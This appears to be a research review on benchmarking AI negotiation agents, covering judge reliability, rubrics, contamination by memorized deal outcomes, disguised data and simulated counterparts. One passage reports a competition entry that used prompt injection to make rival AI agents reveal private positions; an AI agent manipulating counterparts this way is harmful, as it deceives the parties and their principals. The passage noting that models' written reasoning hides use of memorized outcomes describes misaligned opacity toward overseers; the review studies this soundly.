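| *PieArena* | Reputation | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| *Legal Research Bench* | Rubric items | 0.64 | 0.71 to 0.73 |

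The models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, which makes them useful for grading thousands of negotiations cheaply. But people agree so little about satisfaction that matching them doesn't make the models' grades reliable.

The three attorneys behind the legal research figures also disagreed more than those figures suggest. On average, each attorney agreed with the majority on 83.4 percent of items. At least two of the three are always in the majority, so if each attorney's own vote counts, the average can't fall below 67 percent, and 83.4 percent means that all three agreed on only about half of the items.

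*Everyone is unique* (2026), a study of debt-collection negotiations, reports that nearly 73 percent of a model judge's scores were within one standard deviation of the human scores, and concludes that the judge is a reliable proxy. But if human scores follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of individual human ratings would also fall in that range. This suggests that the judge behaves like one more human rater, which is reassuring only if the human raters give similar scores.

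Averages can also make a judge look better than it is. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, a model judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the average from blind human reviewers. The reviewers' own scores for the same answer typically differed by 23.9 points. A judge that scored half the answers 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low would have an average error of zero.

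In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini met the study's standard for replacing a human reviewer when it graded answers written by people, with a single expert's grades as the reference. It failed when it graded answers written by models. Someone designing a benchmark for agents could miss this problem by checking a judge only on lawyers' redlines. For RedlineBench, micro1 gives no figure for how often its three model judges agree with lawyers.

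### Whether rubrics recognise better work

Graders can agree on every criterion of a rubric that measures the wrong things. To test this, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Their instructions varied how deep, precise, complete and nuanced the work should be. Then 51 lawyers either scored the answers with an expert rubric or chose the better of two answers.

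The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubrics did. When the researchers pooled the judgments on each task, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, versus 4.7 for rubrics.

Individual judgments were much less reliable. Lawyers comparing two answers chose the intended better one 66.9 percent of the time, while the rubric scores favored it 54.2 percent of the time. Pooling the judgments explains much of the difference between 66.9 percent and the near-perfect correlation. The study collected about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task. If each comparison is independently right two-thirds of the time, the majority of 17 will be right more than 90 percent of the time. A benchmark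 with only one or two lawyers per task wouldn't get that benefit.

The rubrics may have failed partly because their criteria were too coarse. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion, the better and worse answers got the same mark. For a contract, a criterion such as "caps liability" would give equal credit to a well-drafted cap and a clumsy one. But the rubrics may also have tested legal content well, and the instructions to the model may not have changed that content much. The study can't separate these explanations.

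Comparisons can also be skewed by length. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated some of the worse ones to make them longer than the better ones. From 300 new comparisons, they estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. Some of the preference for length may be justified, because a careful answer often needs more space. But extra length is often a fault in a redline, and a grader who liked length might reward the long edits that models made in RedlineBench.

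Model graders also did better with comparisons than with rubrics, but they only loosely reproduced the lawyers' rankings. GPT-5.4's rankings had an average correlation with the lawyers' of 0.375 using comparisons and 0.200 using rubrics. Only one of the 30 tasks was classed as negotiation strategy, and it involved explaining when a warrant expires. The study therefore gives a reason to test the rubrics used in negotiation benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that they fail.

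### Using a range of limits

A designer who can't determine the buyer's maximum can score an agent against several plausible ones. In the machine sale, suppose the maximum was between $105 and $120. An agent that sells at $104 gets between 60 and 96 percent of the surplus, while one that sells at $100 gets between 50 and 80 percent. The ranges overlap, but the first agent does better at every possible maximum, so the designer can rank the two without knowing which maximum is right.

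The ranking becomes less certain if the buyer's maximum could be as low as $102. If every maximum from $102 to $120 is equally likely and a refused price means no sale, the buyer would accept $104 about 89 percent of the time, so the seller's expected gain is $21.33. At $100 the gain is a certain $20. At $108 the expected gain is $18.67, because the buyer would refuse a third of the time.

This is a better standard than closeness to $100 because it rewards a higher price only while the extra money is worth the risk. But it still depends on the range the designer sets. A designer who wrongly rules out $102 will reward agents for pushing too hard. For a merger, the defensible range may be too wide to rank the agents, in which case the benchmark should report a tie.

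### Using several experts

RedlineBench draws on several lawyers because, as micro1 says, "there is rarely a single right move" in contract redlining. In one deal, the lawyers negotiated hard over how often the software must be available but disagreed about whether that issue was central.

The mediation study by Chen and colleagues shows how much a score can depend on the choice of expert. A model rated how similar simulated mediations were to three human references. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.778 against one and 0.678 against another, and it beat GPT-4o on two of the three. But when the researchers counted only the closest match for each case, GPT-4o scored slightly higher, at 0.800 to 0.794. The two models are too close to rank, but a benchmark with only one reference could easily have suggested that one was better.

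Scoring an agent by its closest match is fairer to one with an unusual but sensible approach. However, the match has to be to a whole negotiation. One lawyer might accept a low liability cap in return for a better price, while another accepts a worse price to get a high cap. If each term were matched separately, an agent that accepted both the low cap and the worse price would match each lawyer on one term, even though neither lawyer would sign that deal.

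Model judges may also undo some of the benefit of using several experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. Everyone gave similar scores on ten answers. On the other five, one examiner read the grading rules differently from the other two. Twenty-two models gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none consistently reproduced the minority view.

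A designer who chooses the judge that agrees most with the experts will tend to choose one that ignores the minority view. If a third of experienced lawyers would refuse a clause, an agent that refuses it should not automatically fail. The benchmark could keep each expert's rubric separate and report how many rubrics the agent satisfied.

### Asking the original parties

The original parties could help identify exaggerated demands by confirming their preferences, since they know things that no file contains, such as whether the supplier really needed payment in 30 days. However, people may adjust their memories after the deal to make the result look good, and a company that expects to negotiate with the same customer next year has a reason to keep exaggerating.

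Benchmark designers would do better to ask each party about its preferences before the talks and keep the answers sealed. Each party could choose between complete packages, such as a higher price with slow payment or a lower price with fast payment. This is harder to get wrong than rating each term from 1 to 5, because it forces a trade-off. If two managers from the same company choose differently, a single set of payoffs would misrepresent the company.

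Even then, some answers won't make sense. The drug-pricing experiment paired only participants whose preferences and offers were consistent. Excluding inconsistent parties from a benchmark would make it easier to score but less realistic, since real counterparts may not have decided what they want.

### Adding failed talks

Failed negotiations would test whether an agent walks away when it should, but only if the designer can tell which failures were avoidable. In the drug-pricing example, 62 of 100 pairs made no deal, although 23 of those 62 could have traded. An agent should be rewarded for finding a deal for any of those 23 pairs and penalised for forcing one on any of the other 39, but a benchmark that only rewarded matching the record would penalise it in both cases.

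Invented games like the one by Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because the designer knows both limits. *PieArena* ranks only models that first pass a test negotiation where no deal could suit both sides. For failed talks from deal records, a designer could start with the clearest cases. If a buyer's board had approved no more than $50 million and the seller had a signed offer of $60 million from someone else, walking away was almost certainly right. For most other failures, the designer would need the same range of limits as for a completed sale, and would have to leave some unscored.

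## Known outcomes, simulated counterparts and live deals

Even with fair scoring, the Cubic sale may reveal little about an agent's negotiating skill, because the agent's training data may have included the $70 price in the merger agreement. The agent could reject every bid below $70, accept that one, and look like a skilled negotiator. This problem, which researchers call contamination, is probably worst for the deals with the best public records, since large mergers and treaties also get the most press coverage.

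### How much models remember

Much of the evidence comes from economic forecasting, where researchers give a model old information and ask what happened next. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o whether American economic growth exceeded 2.5 percent in various quarters, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0 percent for quarters after it, but only 40 percent for quarters after its training data ended. The 40 percent can only be based on a few quarters, but the first two figures show that the instruction made almost no difference.

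Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a test on a period covered by the training data can't measure forecasting skill, because a perfect forecaster and a perfect memory would give the same answers. A bad score is ambiguous too, since the model may be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. A model may also fail to recall a fact when asked directly but still use it when another prompt triggers it.

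The risk depends on the task. Copying a bid out of a filing is fairly safe because the right answer doesn't depend on later events, but judging whether the bid was low is risky. The risk also affects designers who use a language model to estimate a buyer's limit from an old merger file, because the model could easily put the limit just above the price the buyer went on to pay.

### Telling a model to forget

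The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only what was known on a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Some questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups.

The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap on average. It closed 91 percent for business questions but 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get much more coverage. If so, a model might find it easier to set aside what it knows about an ordinary supply contract than about a climate treaty or a famous takeover.

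The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same set of questions from the last quarter of 2024. That quarter was before the training cutoff they list for DeepSeek-V3.2 and after the one they list for GPT-5.1. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions from after both cutoffs.

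Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose the problem. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067), even though 98.8 percent of their written reasoning didn't mention anything after the cutoff. An agent playing Cubic's board could likewise use a sensible argument about cash flow to justify holding out for $70.

Better prompts help models somewhat to disregard what happened after a cutoff date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, and told it to answer as if the date were no later than the year of the event. With a plain instruction, it correctly answered no 72 percent of the time. When it had to restate the cutoff and then list relevant facts with their dates before answering, the rate rose to almost 90 percent.

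Models can answer no to a direct question about a later event more easily than they can ignore what that event implies. On questions where the later event mattered only indirectly, the same method raised Llama 3.3's success from 39 to 59 percent. These questions are closer to negotiation, because Cubic's board has to decide whether $60 is enough, not say whether the sale went through. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's success on these questions from 51 to 25 percent.

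### Changing names and facts

A designer can also disguise the deal, but a model may still recognise it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of companies' calls with investors, then gave them to GPT-4o. It still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and more than 85 percent of the calls by each of the seven largest American technology companies they tested. It also recognised a much less famous company, the furniture maker Ethan Allen, from a passage about shipping delays and a large order, and got the quarter and year right.

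Swapping details between documents hides a company's identity better than blanking them out. In *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, Greve and Sablica (2025) removed the company and executive names from calls by 35 companies in the same sector, then swapped some of the other organisations and products between similar passages. Before the swap, Gemini 2.5 Flash could name the company behind 93 percent of these passages, and GPT-4o could do so for 89 percent. Afterwards, they could still name it for 60 and 56 percent. The method found suitable partners for only about 4 percent of all passages.

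The swaps can also produce nonsense. After an exchange with the video-game company Activision Blizzard, one passage from IBM reported growth in its "Candy Crush and iX business", yet both models still identified IBM. Such a file would make a negotiating agent's task less realistic, and the agent might still recall the answer.

Even a disguise that hides the parties' identities removes information that a negotiator would use. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to predict cuts in companies' credit ratings from transcripts of calls. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized the results. Its predictions were better with the original transcripts than with disguised ones. Removing numbers and the names of companies and people lost more information than removing places. As Wu and colleagues point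 out, laying off 10,000 workers may mean one thing at a struggling retailer and another at a profitable technology company.

They also found little sign that memory had improved the predictions for earlier calls. Contamination is therefore more serious in some cases than in others, and a designer who disguises a file without first testing for contamination may accept the drawbacks of disguising it for no benefit.

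In a negotiation the numbers are harder to disguise than the names, because they determine what a good deal is. Suppose a designer multiplies every price in the Cubic file by 1.3. The $60 first bid becomes $78 and the agreed price becomes $91, but the bid is still 35 percent above the earlier share price, and the agreed price is still about 17 percent above the bid. An agent that recognised the deal could use these ratios to work out the agreed price. Changing the ratios would prevent this, but then the file would describe a different negotiation, and the recorded outcome would no longer show what these parties would accept.

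The mediation benchmark *SoCRATES* (2026) starts from research on real conflicts and has a language model rewrite them with fictional parties. The model is instructed to choose names that capture the parties' essence and to include specific dates and amounts. These details should make the conflicts vivid, but may also make them easier to recognise. The model is also told to write a history that makes the impasse feel inevitable, which real parties in the middle of a dispute rarely have.

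### WarAgent and the match with history

Some researchers test simulations against known outcomes. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to play the countries in the First World War, the Second World War and China's Warring States period. Each country has a profile of its leadership, armed forces, resources, history, policies and public mood. After a trigger, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the countries exchange messages, form or betray alliances, mobilise and declare war. The researchers judged the simulation partly by how accurately it reproduced what happened.

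Hua and colleagues recognised that a model might just repeat the history it had read, so they renamed the countries and made minor changes to the facts. But the sample profile of Britain describes a small island with large colonies and a navy bigger than the next two combined. Unless the disguised version changed those details too, a model could probably still identify Britain.

A match with history would be weak evidence even if the models had no memory of it. If diplomacy had a 30 percent chance of preventing war in July 1914, a perfect simulation would end in peace in about three runs out of ten, and a score based on the historical record would count those runs as mistakes. The profiles also reflect hindsight, because their writers knew which grievances and policies had mattered.

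### Checking for memory that remains

No disguise is certain to work, so a designer needs ways to detect leftover memory. Three tests from other fields could be adapted to negotiation.

The first changes only the date. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) gave models identical economic statistics under a real or a false date and compared the forecasts. With the data for November 15, 2008, every model predicted lower values under the real date, though the explanations almost never mentioned later events. The difference doesn't prove that the models used hindsight, because the financial crisis was already public knowledge in November 2008 and a real forecaster would have taken it into account. Similarly, a merger agent could legitimately bargain differently in a year when credit was scarce.

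Changing the private instructions avoids that ambiguity. *APeB* (2026) tests whether models can predict purchases from a shopper's history. To check whether the models were relying on memory, it replaced the history with another shopper's in 500 sessions. The models did about as well with the wrong history as with none, and much better with the right one, which suggests they were using the history. A negotiation benchmark could give the agent a playbook with different priorities. If the agent still steered toward the recorded terms, it would probably be remembering them.

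*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures recall separately and checks whether the model's signal depends on it. Researchers could apply this to old mergers by first asking the agent how each one ended, then comparing its bargaining results on the deals it recalled and the ones it didn't. Famous deals may also be easier for other reasons, so researchers would need to match the two groups by deal size and number of bidders.

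### Deals that end after the training data

The strongest remedy is to test a model only on deals that ended after its training cutoff. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to predicting whether announced mergers will close on the agreed terms, attract a higher bid or collapse. Its test set has 404 large deals from February to December 2025.

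The system could use only filings, company announcements and other reliably dated sources from before the forecast. It had no access to news feeds or the open web, because websites revise old pages and search tools can return newer information despite a date filter. This is a particular danger with agents, which could look up the outcome during a negotiation.

Restricting the documents doesn't remove what a model has already learned in training. If its training data ran to the end of 2025, its forecast could still reflect a deal's collapse in June, even if it was given only filings from March. Jajal and colleagues therefore also required the training data of every model, including those that search the documents, to end before the test period. With both safeguards, their system beat forecasts derived from share prices, scoring 0.151 against 0.199 on a Brier score (lower is better) that gives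 failed deals as much weight as completed ones.

This protection is temporary, because later models' training data may include the outcomes of those 404 deals. Each generation of models therefore needs a new set of deals. The problem would be harder for negotiation benchmarks than for forecasting ones, because the background section of a merger filing appears only after the parties have signed. A designer would have to wait for the filing, build the simulation quickly, and exclude any model trained after it appeared.

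Another option is to test models before anyone knows the answer. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects models' estimates of economic indicators before the official release. This can change the results a lot. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts looked as good as standard ones when it was prompted to imagine an earlier date, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale.

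Parties to a current negotiation could similarly ask agents for sealed advice and open it after the deal. The agents could not have memorized the outcome, but the test would show only what they recommended, not how the other side would have responded.

### Who supplies the other side's reply

As in the Cubic example, a designer has to invent the other side's reply whenever an agent makes a move that the original party didn't, and the rest of the negotiation depends on that reply.

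A fixed program, like the one in TERMS-Bench, gives every agent the same opponent and has no memory of the deal, but agents can exploit its predictable behavior. Suppose a program selling a bicycle starts at $115 and will accept no less than $80. Each round, it lowers its price by 20 percent of the gap between that price and its limit, whatever the buyer does. A buyer can bring the asking price down to about $84 by repeating a low offer for ten rounds, though most human sellers would stop replying long before then.

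A language model can respond to arguments and unexpected proposals, but different models behave differently. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a sealed-bid auction in which the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one, though the second model's bids were usually close. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so a score based on efficiency alone would have shown no difference between the models.

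Models can also be weaker or stronger negotiators than people. Two of the small OpenAI models that Shah and colleagues tested conceded far more than human sellers did, so a buyer's agent would look much better against them than against people. In *PieArena*, two copies of GPT-5 found more joint gains than pairs of students did, so GPT-5 may be a more helpful partner than most people.

A model playing the counterpart can be contaminated too. If it has memorized that the parties agreed on $70, it may concede at that price, and an agent that hasn't memorized the deal would then seem to have reached the actual price by skill.

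Some tactics work only on machines. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a competition run by MIT researchers, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One high-performing entry got its opponents to reveal their private positions through prompt injection, which means putting commands in a message in the hope that the other model will obey them. A human purchasing manager would just find the message strange. Other results might carry over better to negotiations with people. Warm agents consistently beat cold ones, and opponents routinely walked away from an agent designed to be ruthless.

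People are the most realistic counterparts, but they are expensive and their results vary a lot. If two agents' average shares of the surplus differ by 5 percentage points, and individual results have a standard deviation of 25 points, reliably detecting the difference would take roughly 400 negotiations per agent. That is several times as many as *PieArena* had in either of its exercises with students.

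### When rankings change

The six-party games of Abdelnabi and colleagues show how much a ranking can depend on the setup. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran three models on several versions of the games. They also tested a simple rule where each party in turn adjusts the previous proposal in its own favor, one issue at a time, until the proposal meets that party's minimum. The table shows how often the final deal was acceptable to at least five parties, including the two with a veto.

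| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 55% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% | 68% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% | 83% |

Mistral-Small does much better than GPT-4o mini in the base game but much worse in game 3. The models played each game only 20 times, so the ten-point gap between Mistral-Small and Qwen2.5-72B in game 2 amounts to two deals and means little. The fall from 80 percent to zero is much too large to be chance.

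The prompt also affects results. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried 16 versions of the prompt, which included or left out steps such as reviewing earlier proposals and planning ahead. GPT-4o mini's success rate in the base game ranged from 5 to 65 percent, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80 and 95 percent. An earlier reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), also found that results depended on prompt structure, and that larger models generally did better.

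The models' ranking can also change when one of the other parties behaves differently. When all six parties were willing to compromise, Qwen2.5-72B reached acceptable deals in 85 percent of games, GPT-4 in 81 percent and GPT-4o mini in 55 percent. When one party tried to prevent a deal, the figures were 85, 63 and 90 percent, so GPT-4o mini went from last to first. The GPT-4 results come from the original study, whose setup the later team couldn't fully reconstruct. GPT-4o mini's improvement when a party was trying to prevent a deal is also hard to explain, which is a reason to doubt that the score measures negotiating skill.

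The software can also affect the results. In the reproduction, most apparent leaks of private information happened because a model left out a formatting marker, and the program then showed the model's confidential notes to the other parties.

These models are old, and stronger ones may be less sensitive. But the remedy for any model is to run the agents against several counterparts and with several prompts, and to publish the ranking for each. If one agent leads against a fixed program, two different language models and a sample of people, its lead probably doesn't depend on one opponent's quirks. If the order keeps changing, an average would hide the most useful result, which is that the ranking depends on the counterpart or the prompt.

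### From benchmark scores to live deals

PYMNTS reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting contracts are binding, but it gives no benchmark scores for these agents. None of the studies cited here compares agents' benchmark scores with the terms those agents got in live negotiations, so the studies provide no evidence that a company choosing the top-ranked agent would get better contracts.

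Kong and colleagues describe *TradeWar* as a controlled way to compare agents and say that its economic score is neither an estimate of welfare nor policy advice.

Companies' own figures don't show how well their agents negotiate unless there is a fair comparison. Suppose a company announces that its agent saves an average of 3 percent on supply contracts. According to PYMNTS, such agents handle more deals than any human team could, so nobody may have negotiated those contracts before. In that case, the 3 percent shows only that negotiating beats accepting the supplier's price, which a mediocre agent might also achieve. The average may also cover only the suppliers that agreed to talk. If 40 percent refused, the saving over all the contracts would be 1.8 percent. Usage figures, such as the thousands of sellers who tried FishBargain, are even weaker evidence of the quality of the deals.

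A company could measure the link directly by randomly assigning similar suppliers to agents with different benchmark scores. It would then compare prices, the share of talks that ended in a deal, late deliveries, and how many suppliers renewed. It would need a good number of agents, because the live ranking would match the benchmark's by luck one time in six with three agents and one time in 120 with five. The company would also have to let agents it expected to do badly negotiate real contracts, which few purchasing departments would accept for anything important.

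In a safer version, the agent would draft each offer and an employee would decide what to send. This would show whether agents with higher scores draft offers that experienced buyers prefer. But whenever the employee sent something else, the test would not show how the supplier would have responded to the agent's offer.
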